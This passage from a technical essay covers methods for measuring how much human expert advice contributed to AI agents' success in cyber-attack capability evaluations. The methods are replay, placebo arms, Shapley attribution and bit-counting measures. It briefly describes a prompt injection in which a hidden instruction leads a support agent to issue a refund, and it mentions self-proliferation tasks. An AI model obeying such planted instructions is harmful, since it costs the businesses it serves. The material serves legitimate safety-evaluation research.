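AISLE answered the general complaint about hand-picked code before Semgrep published. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that has a cheap model write notes on each file, look for flaws and then review its own findings several times. He ran it with six models on the complete FreeBSD file, three times each. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the fixed version. He argues that scanning the whole system would give the same result because the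 scanner treats each file separately.

This is good evidence that finding the FreeBSD flaw does not require a person to pick out the function. The scanner still contains human help, because its prompts include examples chosen for common classes of flaw. When Fort scanned all of FreeBSD's central code, hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and people and stronger AI tools then had to examine the 30 to 40 most promising. He does not claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw again.

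Another security company obtained that result with an older Anthropic model. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw three times but never found the OpenBSD flaw. The prompts told the models which lines to read, but those lines came from an earlier step in which the same model divided the file into sections for separate copies to examine. People at Vidoc chose the file but did not pick out the section with the flaw.

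This is the most useful test for attribution. In Semgrep's experiment, Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts when given the complete file, but did far better once a person had isolated the function. Vidoc's result suggests that the model can narrow the search itself if someone tells it to divide the file first. That instruction would suit almost any file, so the model deserves most of the credit for finding the right place. The comparison is not exact because Vidoc, which also sells a security product, judged its own results and used a different standard from Semgrep's.

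None of these tests establishes how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models. Epoch AI's independent review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a large advance in turning known flaws into working attacks, which the companies' tests barely covered. It was less conclusive about finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 average in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. A cleaner experiment would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget at every level of help, from providing the whole project to providing a single function, and include code with the flaws already fixed at each level to count false alarms.

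## Replaying a run from the moment of an intervention

Ablation shows what advice like I2 is worth across many runs of the exercise. To find out what it did in the run that actually took place, evaluators can return to the moment just before the expert sent it. Counterfactual replay has four steps:

1. Restore the agent's history, its machine and the simulated network to their state just before the intervention.
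2. Send the recorded intervention and let the same agent continue to the end, with the time it had left in the original run.
3. Restore the same state again, send a placebo intervention (a message with no useful content) and let the agent continue.
4. Repeat both many times and compare the success rates.

Suppose, with figures invented like the rest of the run, that the agent succeeds in 15 of 20 continuations with I2 (75%) and in 7 of 20 with a neutral message (35%). The effect of I2 is then 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 68, as in the ablation.

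In both arms, the script from the ablation replaces the expert for the rest of the run, but the evaluators have to disable its line for I2. Six attacks on the web server have already failed by this point, so the script would otherwise send the real advice right after the placebo.

The evaluators also have to repeat the continuation with I2, even though the original run succeeded. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) replayed 50 successful and 50 failed runs in each of seven multi-agent set-ups. Without any changes, replays of the successful runs succeeded between 36.7% and 100% of the time, depending on the set-up, and replays of the failed runs succeeded between 1.0% and 42.1% of the time. An original success is therefore partly luck, and evaluators who treated it as a 100% success rate and compared it with the placebo's 35% would credit I2 with 65 percentage points instead of 40.

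### Choosing the placebo

Pausing a run and sending any message at all may help the agent, for instance by prompting it to reread its notes. The placebo arm includes this effect, so subtracting its success rate from the success rate with I2 leaves only what the content of I2 added.

A neutral message is hard to write. "Keep going" would be a poor placebo for I2, because the agent is attacking the web server and could take it as approval. That would lower the success rate in the placebo arm and make I2 look more useful than it was. A safer message is "This is an automated status message, and no reply is needed."

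The placebo should also reach the agent in the same way as the original message. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from a user, a tool or its memory. Changing the source shifted the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

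*SPROUT* (2026), which trains programming agents from restored checkpoints, reports that an agent given an outside hint often recited it, quoted expected values from it or cited it to justify later actions. For training, *SPROUT* therefore writes the guidance as a step in the agent's own voice. Evaluators replaying I2 should instead keep the advice as an outside message, because that is how the agent received it, and the agent's deference to it is part of the advice's effect.

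As in the randomised live runs, evaluators can add a third arm with a general message, such as "try something else". If the agent succeeded in 12 of 20 continuations after that message, telling it to change course would account for 25 of the 40 points, and naming the backup service for the other 15. With only 20 continuations per arm, though, those 15 points could easily be chance. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) uses hints of increasing specificity to separate what a model doesn't do unprompted from what it can't do. It gave three Claude models either general advice on scientific practice, a warning about one specific error, or the full strategy of a stronger model. The models adopted the strategy when the hint stated it in full. These hints were in the opening prompt, but the same grading would work at a restored state.

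### How replay differs from ablation

The ablation also gave 40 points for I2, but the two methods can give different results. An ablation covers every run the agent might have had, including those in which it leaves the web server without being advised to. If only half of all runs reached the stage where six attacks had failed, a message that added 40 points at that stage would add about 20 in the ablation.

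The difference is larger for I3, which was worth only 5 points in the ablation. Suppose the run is replayed from just after the agent misread the error message, and the agent succeeds in 16 of 20 continuations with I3 and 11 of 20 with a placebo. I3 is then worth 25 points in this run. Both results could be right, because the misreading occurs in a fifth of runs, and a gain of 25 points in those runs averages to 5 points overall.

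*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses replay to find out why agents fail, notes that full reruns are costly, and hard to interpret because they can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. Replay removes the variation from before the fork, where the continuations separate. But it tests only one moment in one run, and the interval of 12 to 68 points reflects only chance after that moment. Even a thousand continuations would not show whether I2 would have helped if the agent had spent its first hour differently.

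An inability claim concerns what attackers could achieve in general, so the ablation is usually more relevant. Replay is better for checking a statement about a particular run, such as a developer's claim that the agent would have found the weakness without the expert's advice.

### Causal Agent Replay

Causal Agent Replay, which Shah published in June 2026, looks for the step that caused a run to fail. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund command did the damage, but the agent had decided to issue it one step earlier.

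Shah describes the run as a causal model. At step k the agent has a state s_k, made up of its instructions, tool descriptions and full message history. It draws an action a_k from its policy (here, the language model), and the environment returns a result o_k. At the end, a scoring function gives the run an outcome y between 0 and 1. An intervention changes one of these elements, and the agent then makes all its later decisions afresh. Those decisions are partly random, so Shah repeats each continuation many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

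The software offers five operations, each of which would have a use in the invented run:

| Operation | What it changes | Possible use in the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Draws the agent's action again from the same state | See how often the agent leaves the web server on a second try |
| Action | Forces a particular action | Make the agent examine the backup service without advising it to |
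| Observation | Replaces the result of a command | Give the agent a clearer error message |
| Context | Edits the message history | Put a placebo in place of I2 |
| Policy | Swaps the model from that step on | Let a weaker model continue after I2 |

The last operation could be especially informative. If a much weaker model also succeeds after I2, the hard part of the task was probably choosing the right service.

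To find the decisive step, Shah resamples each step in turn. Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it, so even an irrelevant step can appear to matter because the agent gets another chance at the decisive one. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero, meaning that up to that step a new decision can still save the run.

This rule is sensible, but its result can depend on how many continuations the evaluator runs. A version for human help would select the last message whose removal still lowers the success rate. With 20 continuations per arm, the interval for I3 runs from −3 to 53 points, which includes zero, so the rule would select I2. With 80 per arm and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 11 to 39 points, so the rule would select I3.

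A single decisive step may not exist if two steps cause the failure together. Shah tested this case on a synthetic model with three steps, in which the outcome is bad only if the first two both go wrong. Shah gives the total effect to be shared as 0.91, which implies that a redrawn step has a 0.3 chance of going wrong, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, more than the total of 0.91.

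Shah uses the Shapley value to divide the total among the steps. Calculating it exactly would take too many runs for a long task, so the software estimates it by sampling random orders of the steps. It estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered, whose exact shares are 0.455 each, and about 0 for the third. The three estimates add up to 0.909, and the true total is 0.91.

The test shows that the calculation works when someone has built the right answer into the model, but not how well the method finds causes in a real agent's run, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

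### ReplayRCA and the paired placebo

In *ReplayRCA* (October 2026), Canale and Soulis used replay to test how well models diagnose other models' mistakes. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. When an agent failed, a second model read the whole run, chose one step and proposed one action to replace the agent's own. Canale and Soulis then restored the state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue.

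They scored each repair against a paired placebo, in which the agent's original action is carried out again at the same step:

repair score = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

Each success rate came from five continuations. The placebo accounts for any effect of the restart and for the agent's chance of recovering by itself.

One of their examples shows why the placebo has to be at the same step. The agent had handled a late delivery correctly but failed to send the customer the required e-mail. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models proposed a proper e-mail at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times. Without a placebo, that would look like a harmless mistake. But the agent succeeded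 in three of five continuations when it repeated its original action at that step, so the repair scored −60 points. (With five continuations per arm, this difference could still be chance.)

The placebo can also change how models compare. Agents succeeded in 53.2% of continuations after repairs by DeepSeek V4 Pro and 55.8% after repairs by Grok 4.7. But agents more often recovered by themselves at the steps DeepSeek chose, so DeepSeek scored 42.3 points, while Grok had the best score at 51.3. Grok's interval runs from 40 to 63 points, and no difference between any two of the 13 models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

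Canale and Soulis tested the diagnosing models on 62 calibrated failures. A failure qualified if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and then succeeded in at most one of five continuations after repeating its own action at an early checkpoint. These criteria leave plenty of room for a repair to help, which makes sense for comparing the models. Evaluators measuring human help should not select moments this way, because keeping only those where the agent was least likely to recover alone would exaggerate how much it usually needs the expert.

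Five continuations are also too few to assess a single intervention. They can only measure success rates in steps of 20 percentage points, and the standard error of a single repair score can exceed 30 points. Canale and Soulis can draw conclusions because they average over 62 failures, but an evaluator who wants to know how I2 affected one run needs many more continuations from that point.

The same study tested whether models that diagnose failures well also prevent them. A supervising model watched each run live and could replace one action, just before the agent did something irreversible. The supervisor was not told whether the run would fail, and Canale and Soulis included 25 runs that were going to succeed. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards, significantly higher than the 30.6 it scored when supervising them live. As a supervisor, it tended to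 intervene early and tell the agent to read something, which left the later decision to the agent. The researchers found no clear difference for the three other models tested in both roles.

One model out of four is limited evidence, and none of the supervisors was human. Still, an expert steering a run is in the same position as the live supervisor. An expert who convincingly explains the run's turning point afterwards may not have sent the most useful message at the time, so evaluators should replay the messages the expert actually sent.

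### Checking that the restored state is accurate

Replay can mislead if the restored state differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in November 2026 using an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. A fixed program chose every action, so no language model could introduce differences.

The five copies of each state looked and behaved identically in all 24 cases. But they departed from the original live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The environment used the next number in a random sequence to determine whether a tool failed, and the snapshots did not record its position in that sequence. All five copies restarted from the same position, while the live run had moved on. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position as well, the restored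 copies matched the live run in all 24 states.

Evaluators therefore can't verify a snapshot just by comparing copies of it. They need to compare it with the live run or with a state rebuilt by rerunning all the earlier commands. Rebuilt states also matched the live run in all 24 cases. If both arms start from the same faulty copy, the difference between them may be a fair estimate for that copy but not for the original run. In the invented run, for example, a restored tool server might crash at the same early moment in every continuation.

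Checking only the final result would have missed the problem. The program kept retrying until its commands worked, so the errors never changed the final grade in this test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such errors would change what a language-model agent does. A less persistent agent might well give up after an unlucky failure.

In a second environment, copying the saved database files back had no effect because the program kept using the version in its memory. The program gave no error message, but a check of the restored data revealed the problem.

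None of the earlier replay methods they examined has a reported measure of how accurately it restores a run. Shah's software can report how often the agent repeats its original actions, but Shah gives no figure. Canale and Soulis do check that every result before the fork matches the original run, which is easier in their environment because it has no randomness.

### From failures to human help

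Shah designed a method to explain failures, as did Canale and Soulis. To assess human help, evaluators would start from a successful run, replace the expert's message with a placebo and measure how often the agent no longer succeeds. This requires little change to the method, except that the replacement must be a message because I2 consists entirely of text. Canale and Soulis, by contrast, deliberately prevented the diagnosing model from sending the agent any text that could contain a plan.

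No published study appears to have replayed runs from the recorded interventions of a human expert. Huang and colleagues replayed successful runs, but they corrected the agents' own errors, rather than removing human help, to see whether the outcome would change. In four of their seven set-ups, these corrections turned 23 to 46 percentage points more of the failed runs into successes than replaying without changes did.

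*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tests something closer to I2. It starts six decision systems from the same 116 states, with the same history and remaining budget, and varies the advice they receive. A general hint to consider "possible dependencies among task requirements" changed success rates by −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. Adding a worked example, in which a mug has to be heated before it goes on the table, raised one system's success rate from 41.7% to 58.3% but lowered the strongest system's from 89.7% to 85.3%. The researchers wrote the advice and repeated it at every step, so it differs from a single message sent by an expert watching the run. But the results suggest that the value of I2 for one agent may not predict its value for the next model.

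### Who plays the expert after the fork

If the expert had not sent I2, they would probably have said something else later. Evaluators have to decide who, if anyone, acts as the expert after the fork, and the answer can change the result considerably. These invented results show how:

| Who acts as the expert | Success with I2 | Success with the placebo | Effect of I2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 35 points |
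| The old script | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 40 points |
| A fresh expert | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 15 points |
| A language model | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 20 points |

If nobody fills the role, apart from software that restarts the tool server, the evaluators learn how much I2 helps an agent that gets no further advice. This version is the easiest to repeat. It suits a threat in which an attacker asks a knowledgeable person one question and then lets the agent work alone.

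Reusing the old script keeps the user's later messages, but they may no longer fit the new run. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in turning recorded programming sessions into tests for new agents. It uses a language model to send the user's recorded requests in their original order, each when the right conditions arise. Otherwise the model stays silent, and the agent receives a neutral instruction to continue.

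*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) found that this simulated user was often too passive. In 96.1% of 178 replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. This passivity matters more in the placebo arm, where the agent still needs help, so the evaluators would underestimate the success rate without I2 and give the message too much credit.

A fresh expert can respond to whatever happens, and might give similar advice ten minutes after the placebo. In that case, the 15 points in the table measure the value of giving the advice sooner, since both arms have access to the expert's knowledge. The fresh expert should not know the solution or which message the agent received. This rules out the original expert, who has already seen the agent get in through the backup service. Forty continuations would also take a lot of expert time.

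Having a language model play the user is cheaper, and the model can adapt. Kim and colleagues had a model infer from each session what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. Their simulated user was passive in only 5.6% of replays, but in 52.2% it asked for work the real user had not requested. When 16 developers reviewed replays of their own sessions, they said 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

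This approach has a particular weakness in the placebo arm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user does not react to situations for which the recording provides no evidence. In the invented run, I2 ended the agent's struggle with the web server, so the recording can't show what the expert would have said after another half hour of failure. The model simulating the expert might also tell the agent that the backup service was the way in, if it has read the whole recording. Evaluators can limit this risk by giving the model only the recording up to the fork.

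For the main result, it seems best to continue the run with either no expert or the script in the expert's place, because other evaluators can then repeat the test. If the threat is a skilled attacker who stays with the agent throughout, a smaller set of continuations with fresh experts would be a useful check. Evaluators should report which option they used alongside the effect, since 40 points and 15 points could both be correct depending on that choice.

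### Models that do not repeat and actions that cannot be undone

A model running on a developer's servers may give different answers to identical requests. Shah explains that this can happen even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness, because small rounding differences depend on how many requests the server handles at once. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent requests to a hosted model at a higher temperature with the same random seed, it repeated none of four comparable answers, while a model on a server they controlled repeated all 34.

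Evaluators therefore can't change one message in a run on a hosted model and attribute every later difference to that message. They can still compare success rates over many continuations, which doesn't require any single continuation to repeat exactly. But if they run all the placebo continuations a month after the others, an unannounced update to the model could look like an effect of I2. Alternating between the arms avoids this. Evaluators can't replay runs on a hosted model after its developer withdraws it, but they can keep a copy of an open-weight model.

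Actions with outside effects are harder to replay. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) rank counterfactual replay as the strongest kind of evidence about what a step contributed, but warn that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services limit the precision of the comparison. Shah excludes real tools with side effects, and the refunds and e-mails in ReplayRCA exist only in a simulation. Wu and colleagues rejected sessions whose main result depended on private credentials or live services. This and their other filters left only 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions.

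The invented exercise avoids the difficulty because the whole network is simulated. In a run on real systems, the agent may have sent an email or changed a customer's records, and restoring its machine won't undo that. Evaluators can replace an outside service with its recorded replies, but there will be no recorded reply to a command the agent didn't send in the original run. Such commands will be most common in the placebo arm, where the agent departs furthest from that run. A safer option is to stop each continuation before its first outside action and score the agent's progress up to that point. This could show whether I2 led the agent to choose the backup service, but not whether the agent's attack would have succeeded.

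## Measuring how much information an intervention carried

Ablation and replay measure what an intervention achieved, but not how much the expert had to tell the agent. An agent that needed help choosing between two options was closer to succeeding alone than one that needed the whole solution. Evaluators can try to measure this difference in bits.

### Information as surprise

Advice carries little information if the agent was about to do the same thing anyway. If the agent would have reached the same idea by itself with probability p, the advice carries

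log₂(1/p) bits

This is 0 bits if the agent was certain to get there, 1 bit if it would have got there half the time, 2 bits for a quarter of the time, and about 10 bits for one time in a thousand. This quantity is usually called surprisal. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out that a model is "surprised" only in this mathematical sense.

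In the invented run, the agent had listed eight services when the expert sent it to the backup service (I2). If all eight were equally likely to be its next target, I2 carried 3 bits. Most of that information came from naming the service, because telling the agent only to leave the web server would have ruled out one of the eight targets and carried log₂(8/7), or about 0.2 bits.

Agents don't choose at random, however, so sampling gives a better estimate. The evaluators restore the state just before I2, as they would for a replay, and let the agent continue without a message until it settles on its next target, which may be the web server again. Suppose it picks the backup service in 5 of 20 continuations (an invented figure, like the others for this run). Then p is 25% and I2 carried 2 bits. The 95% interval for p runs from about 11% to 47%, so I2 could have carried from 1.1 to 3.2 bits.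 If the agent had never picked the backup service, the formula would give infinite bits, and the evaluators could conclude only that I2 probably carried at least 2.8.

The result also depends on how long the agent has to reach the idea. In the replay, the agent broke in after a placebo in 7 of 20 continuations. If the backup service is the only way in, the agent must have turned to it in at least 35% of those continuations. I2 therefore carried at most about 1.5 bits when measured over all the remaining time.

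For I3, the evaluators rerun the agent from just after it misread the error message. If the agent corrects itself in half of the continuations, I3 carried 1 bit. The restart (I1) and "keep going" (I4) carried no information about how to break in, so they count as 0 bits.

Evaluators with access to a model's token probabilities (tokens are the words and word fragments it writes) can calculate surprise without sampling. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) does this to compare models before and after training. It holds the history h fixed and adds up the surprise of each token w₁, w₂, … in an action a:

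surprise(a) = −Σ log p(wᵢ | h, earlier tokens of a)

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. But it measures how unlikely the exact wording was. An agent could express the decision to examine the backup service in hundreds of ways, each improbable even if the decision itself is likely. For a message like I2, it is better to sample continuations and group them by what the agent does.

### Expert best-of-N

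In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a way to collect such figures while an expert steers the agent. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe the method, called expert best-of-N, as follows. Each time the agent is about to act, the evaluators sample N possible actions from the model and rank them by the probability the model gives them. The expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. Choosing option i costs

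log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

so the first option costs 1 bit, the second 2.6, the third 3.6 and the tenth 6.8. The formula assumes that the right action is first on the list with probability 1/2, second with probability 1/6, third with probability 1/12, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1 for an endless list.

Suppose a task takes four steps and the expert chooses options 1, 1, 3 and 1. The choices total 1 + 1 + 3.6 + 1 = 6.6 bits. To convert this into the agent's chance of succeeding alone, the method raises 2 to the power of minus the number of bits, which gives 1/96, or about 1%. A simpler rule would assign i bits to option i. The same choices would then total 6 bits and imply a probability of 1/64, or 1.6%. Nothing in the run shows which rule is right. DeepMind's rule spreads the probability further down the list.

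Both rules have a more serious problem when the expert picks the model's first option ten times in a row. Either rule then counts 10 bits for the expert's choices and puts the agent's chance of success at 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But an agent that always took its own first option would have done exactly the same without an expert.

*Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on a family of openly available models, used the method again to test three models on ten self-proliferation tasks, such as setting up a language model on a cloud server. None of the models completed any task. Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have needed 13,026 bits of expert help for all ten tasks, and it reached 16 of the 45 intermediate milestones. Gemma 2 27B would have needed 12,462 bits and reached 22 milestones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro would have needed 11,046 bits and reached 25. Bits and milestones rank the models in the same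 order, which is some support for using bits to compare models when none of them completes a task.

These totals are meaningless as probabilities. Even the lowest is about 1,100 bits per task, which implies odds of less than 1 in 10^300. Choices from a list can hardly explain such totals, since picking even the hundredth option adds only 13 bits. Much of the total probably comes from the method's last resort, used when no sampled action helps. The evaluators then take a solution written by a person and add up the surprisal of every token, so the total includes bits for the author's wording as well as the ideas.

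### The 2024 critique

Højmark and colleagues tested expert best-of-N on ten tasks easy enough for them to measure the agent's true success rate directly. The agent ran each task 100 times alone. An expert then steered it through three runs of each task, choosing from 16 sampled actions at each step.

When success meant a correct final answer, the estimates were too low on every task. On a debugging task, the method estimated 5%, while the agent alone got every required step right in 30% of runs and the final answer right in 40%. On a task that only required doubling a number eight times, the method estimated 0.4%, which is what eight first choices in a row would produce (1/256), when the true rate was 96%. Across the ten tasks, the correlation between the estimates and the strict success rates was only about 0.3.

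They trace the error to importance sampling, a technique for studying a rare event by making it happen more often and then giving each result a lower weight to correct for this. The expert makes success more common, so each step needs a weight that reflects how often the agent would have made progress alone. If nearly every option would lead to progress, the weight should be close to 1, but in expert best-of-N it is never more than 1/2.

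The method is much more accurate on hard steps. If the options came in random order and a tenth of them were useful, the average weight would be about 8%, close to the correct 10%. If all of them were useful, it would be 50% instead of 100%. Most of the error therefore comes from easy steps, and a long task can contain hundreds of them.

No conversion table can fix this. Suppose an easy task takes few bits and a hard one takes many. An evaluator can add trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", that each add a bit but hardly change the agent's chance of success. Eventually both tasks take the same number of bits, even though the agent nearly always completes the easy one and almost never completes the hard one.

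### The Expert Completion Ratio

The same researchers proposed a replacement for expert best-of-N. At each step, the expert looks at all the sampled actions, counts how many would make progress, and continues with the best one. The share that would make progress is the success rate for that step, and multiplying the shares gives an estimate for the whole task. The researchers used a Bayesian version of this calculation, which also gives an upper estimate. If 10, 8, 5 and 9 of ten actions would make progress at four successive steps, the estimate is 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36%. Expert best-of-N would give 6% if the first option was useful each time. With the new method, a step where all ten actions would make progress no longer lowers the estimate.

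On the debugging task, the new method gave 29.8%, almost exactly the observed 30%. The other results varied more:

| Task | Agent alone, every step right | Agent alone, final answer right | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a script | 1% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program | 30% | 40% | 5% | 29.8% |
| Marathon-pace calculation | 20% | 25% | 0% | 8.2% |
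| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 38% | 48% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 46% | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Food sales spreadsheet | 73% | 95% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 27% | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Freon volumes | 58% | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Double a number eight times | 96% | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

Expert Completion Ratio estimates differed from the strict success rate by an average of 8 percentage points, and expert best-of-N estimates by 43. The researchers counted failed steered runs as zero for the Expert Completion Ratio but left them out for expert best-of-N. Leaving them out should have raised the best-of-N estimates, which were still far too low.

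The new method makes doubtful assumptions. It treats a run as failed once an action makes no progress, although agents often recover from a wasted step, so it can underestimate them. It also assumes that all useful actions leave the agent equally well placed, but the expert always continues from the best one, so the estimate can be too high. And the expert has to judge what counts as progress. When only the final answer matters, the average error rises to 20 points, and on the freon task the method badly underestimated the agent, giving 23.9% against 91%.

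The test also provides little evidence about dangerous tasks, where the true success rate may be one in a thousand or less. Only one of the ten tasks had a strict success rate below 20%, and each estimate came from three steered runs. For rare successes, Højmark and colleagues recommend adapting methods that physicists and engineers use to estimate rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling.

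### Later work

No evaluation published since *Gemma 2* appears to have adopted expert bits or the Expert Completion Ratio. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes a related idea further. It estimates a model's success rate per step by testing it on randomly selected steps, each time starting from a position known to be correct. This needs no expert because the task is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where every step, unlike those in a hacking exercise, has a known right answer.

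DeepMind's 2024 work also introduced the milestone method, which divides a task into ordered stages, starts the agent at each stage from a prepared state and multiplies the success rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method. It examines a four-stage task on which two early Gemini models had failed all ten attempts at every stage, and what those failures imply about an agent that keeps trying.

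The result depends on what happens after a failure. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one stage. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. An expert who restores the last good state after each mistake therefore weakens the claim considerably without giving the agent any information about the task. The calculation allows for guidance from a user only if the guidance never raises the chance of passing a stage above the rate in the test. A hint like I2 would break that condition. Prepared states may also be easier or harder than those the agent reaches by itself, and the test cannot detect such a difference.

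### Advice in the expert's own words

Expert best-of-N restricts the expert to actions the model proposed. I2 was free text, but under best-of-N the expert could not have sent the agent to the backup service if none of the 16 sampled actions involved it.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, offer a measure that works for any text. They calculate how surprising the model's output y is without the human input x, then how surprising it is once the model has read that input. The difference is the information the input supplied, and they divide it by the total:

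human contribution = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

For I2, the evaluators could apply the subtraction to the agent's next target. If the agent picks the backup service 25% of the time without the message and 95% of the time with it, the surprise falls from 2 bits to 0.07 bits, so the message supplied 1.93 bits of information.

Xie and colleagues tested the measure on poems, news articles, and abstracts of papers and patents. It gave higher scores when a person had supplied a full draft than when they had supplied only a summary or a title. Its scores also matched human judgments on 95.93% of 1,500 pairs of texts, but the test included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out the hardest comparisons.

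The measure suits questions of authorship better than questions of capability. If an expert pastes in a long, irrelevant log and the agent copies it into its notes, the copied text counts as a large human contribution. Scoring only the agent's decisions avoids this. Evaluators also need to split up messages that contain several ideas, since the agent may have been close to finding one on its own and far from finding another.

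### Surprising to whom?

The number of bits a message carries depends on which agent receives it and how evaluators estimate what that agent would have done without it. The expert who sent I2 had predicted an 80% chance that the agent would stay on the web server. If the remaining 20% is shared equally among the other seven services, the backup service had a chance of under 3%, and I2 carried 5.1 bits. Sampling the agent's next target gave an estimate of 2 bits, and allowing the agent all the remaining time gave at most 1.5. For a newer agent that turned to the backup service in 16 of 20 continuations without the message, I2 would carry only 0.3 bits. Evaluators should therefore fix the model, its instructions, the starting state and the time allowed before they compare two figures.

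Measuring how surprising the advice would be to other experts can also be useful. Suppose the evaluators show 20 security professionals who don't know the exercise the part of the run before I2, and 12 of them suggest the backup service. Relative to them, I2 carried only 0.7 bits. If the concern is a skilled attacker working with the agent, this figure matters more than the 2 bits, because such an attacker could probably supply the advice.

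An expert who already knows the answer can distort the result by steering the model towards it. Choosing one of 16 actions can convey up to 4 bits, so over ten steps the expert could pass on as much as 40 bits of the solution without writing anything. The bit count is the same whether the expert worked out that the backup service looked weak or had read the answer beforehand. However, knowing the answer helps an expert judge whether an action makes progress, which the Expert Completion Ratio requires. Evaluators could therefore have someone new to the exercise steer the run and an informed expert count the useful actions afterwards.

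Helpers who know the outcome also step in at different moments. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), language models acting as teachers watched a weaker model solve problems and could interrupt it once. Teachers that followed the work live interrupted 90% of attempts, and their interruptions raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Teachers that had seen the whole attempt and knew whether the answer was right interrupted 54%, and their interruptions raised accuracy by 30 points. When following live, two of the four teacher models interrupted at least 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded anyway. The teachers were not human experts, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent needed every hint it received.

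### Why bits do not measure value

A one-bit message can save weeks of work if it tells the agent which of two slow experiments to run. A random 40-character password can carry more than 200 bits and be useless because the account has been closed. *Test-time Prompt Intervention* (2025) defines the value of an intervention as the change it makes to the expected result, which is what ablation and replay estimate. In the invented run, the two measures differ widely:

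| Intervention | Information about the task | Loss when withheld in the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| I1: restart | 0 bits | 55 points |
| I2: examine the backup service | 2 bits | 40 points |
| I3: you misread the message | 1 bit | 5 points |
| I4: keep going | 0 bits | 0 points |

Published tests of hints show the same mismatch. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent has to obtain parts and have lamps built on a budget. A hint about where to buy parts, who could wire them and what to use as stands raised its average from 1.0 lamp to 9.2. The advice on stands mattered most. Without it, the agent rejected suitable stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of the budget. *Sanzaru* (2026) gave teams of agents three versions of the same advice on coordination, from abstract principles to named roles and a set procedure. The most detailed version contained much more information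 than the vaguest, but with GPT-5.6-Luna none of the three did better than no hint.

The number of bits in a piece of advice limits how much it can raise the agent's success rate. If an idea helps the agent just as much when it thinks of it alone as when an expert supplies it, the success rate without the advice must be at least p times the rate with it. For I2, this minimum is 25% of 75%, or about 19%, and the rate in the replay was 35%. Under the same assumption, advice carrying b bits can multiply the success rate by at most 2ᵇ, so 2 bits can at most quadruple it.

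This limit is useful for testing a claim that an agent cannot do a task. If the agent succeeds in 80% of attempts after 2 bits of advice, it should succeed in at least 20% without any, so the claim is hard to defend. The argument can fail if the agent trusts an expert's suggestion more than its own and abandons the same idea too early when working alone. The argument also does not cover repairs such as I1, which the agent could not have made itself.

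### Graded hints

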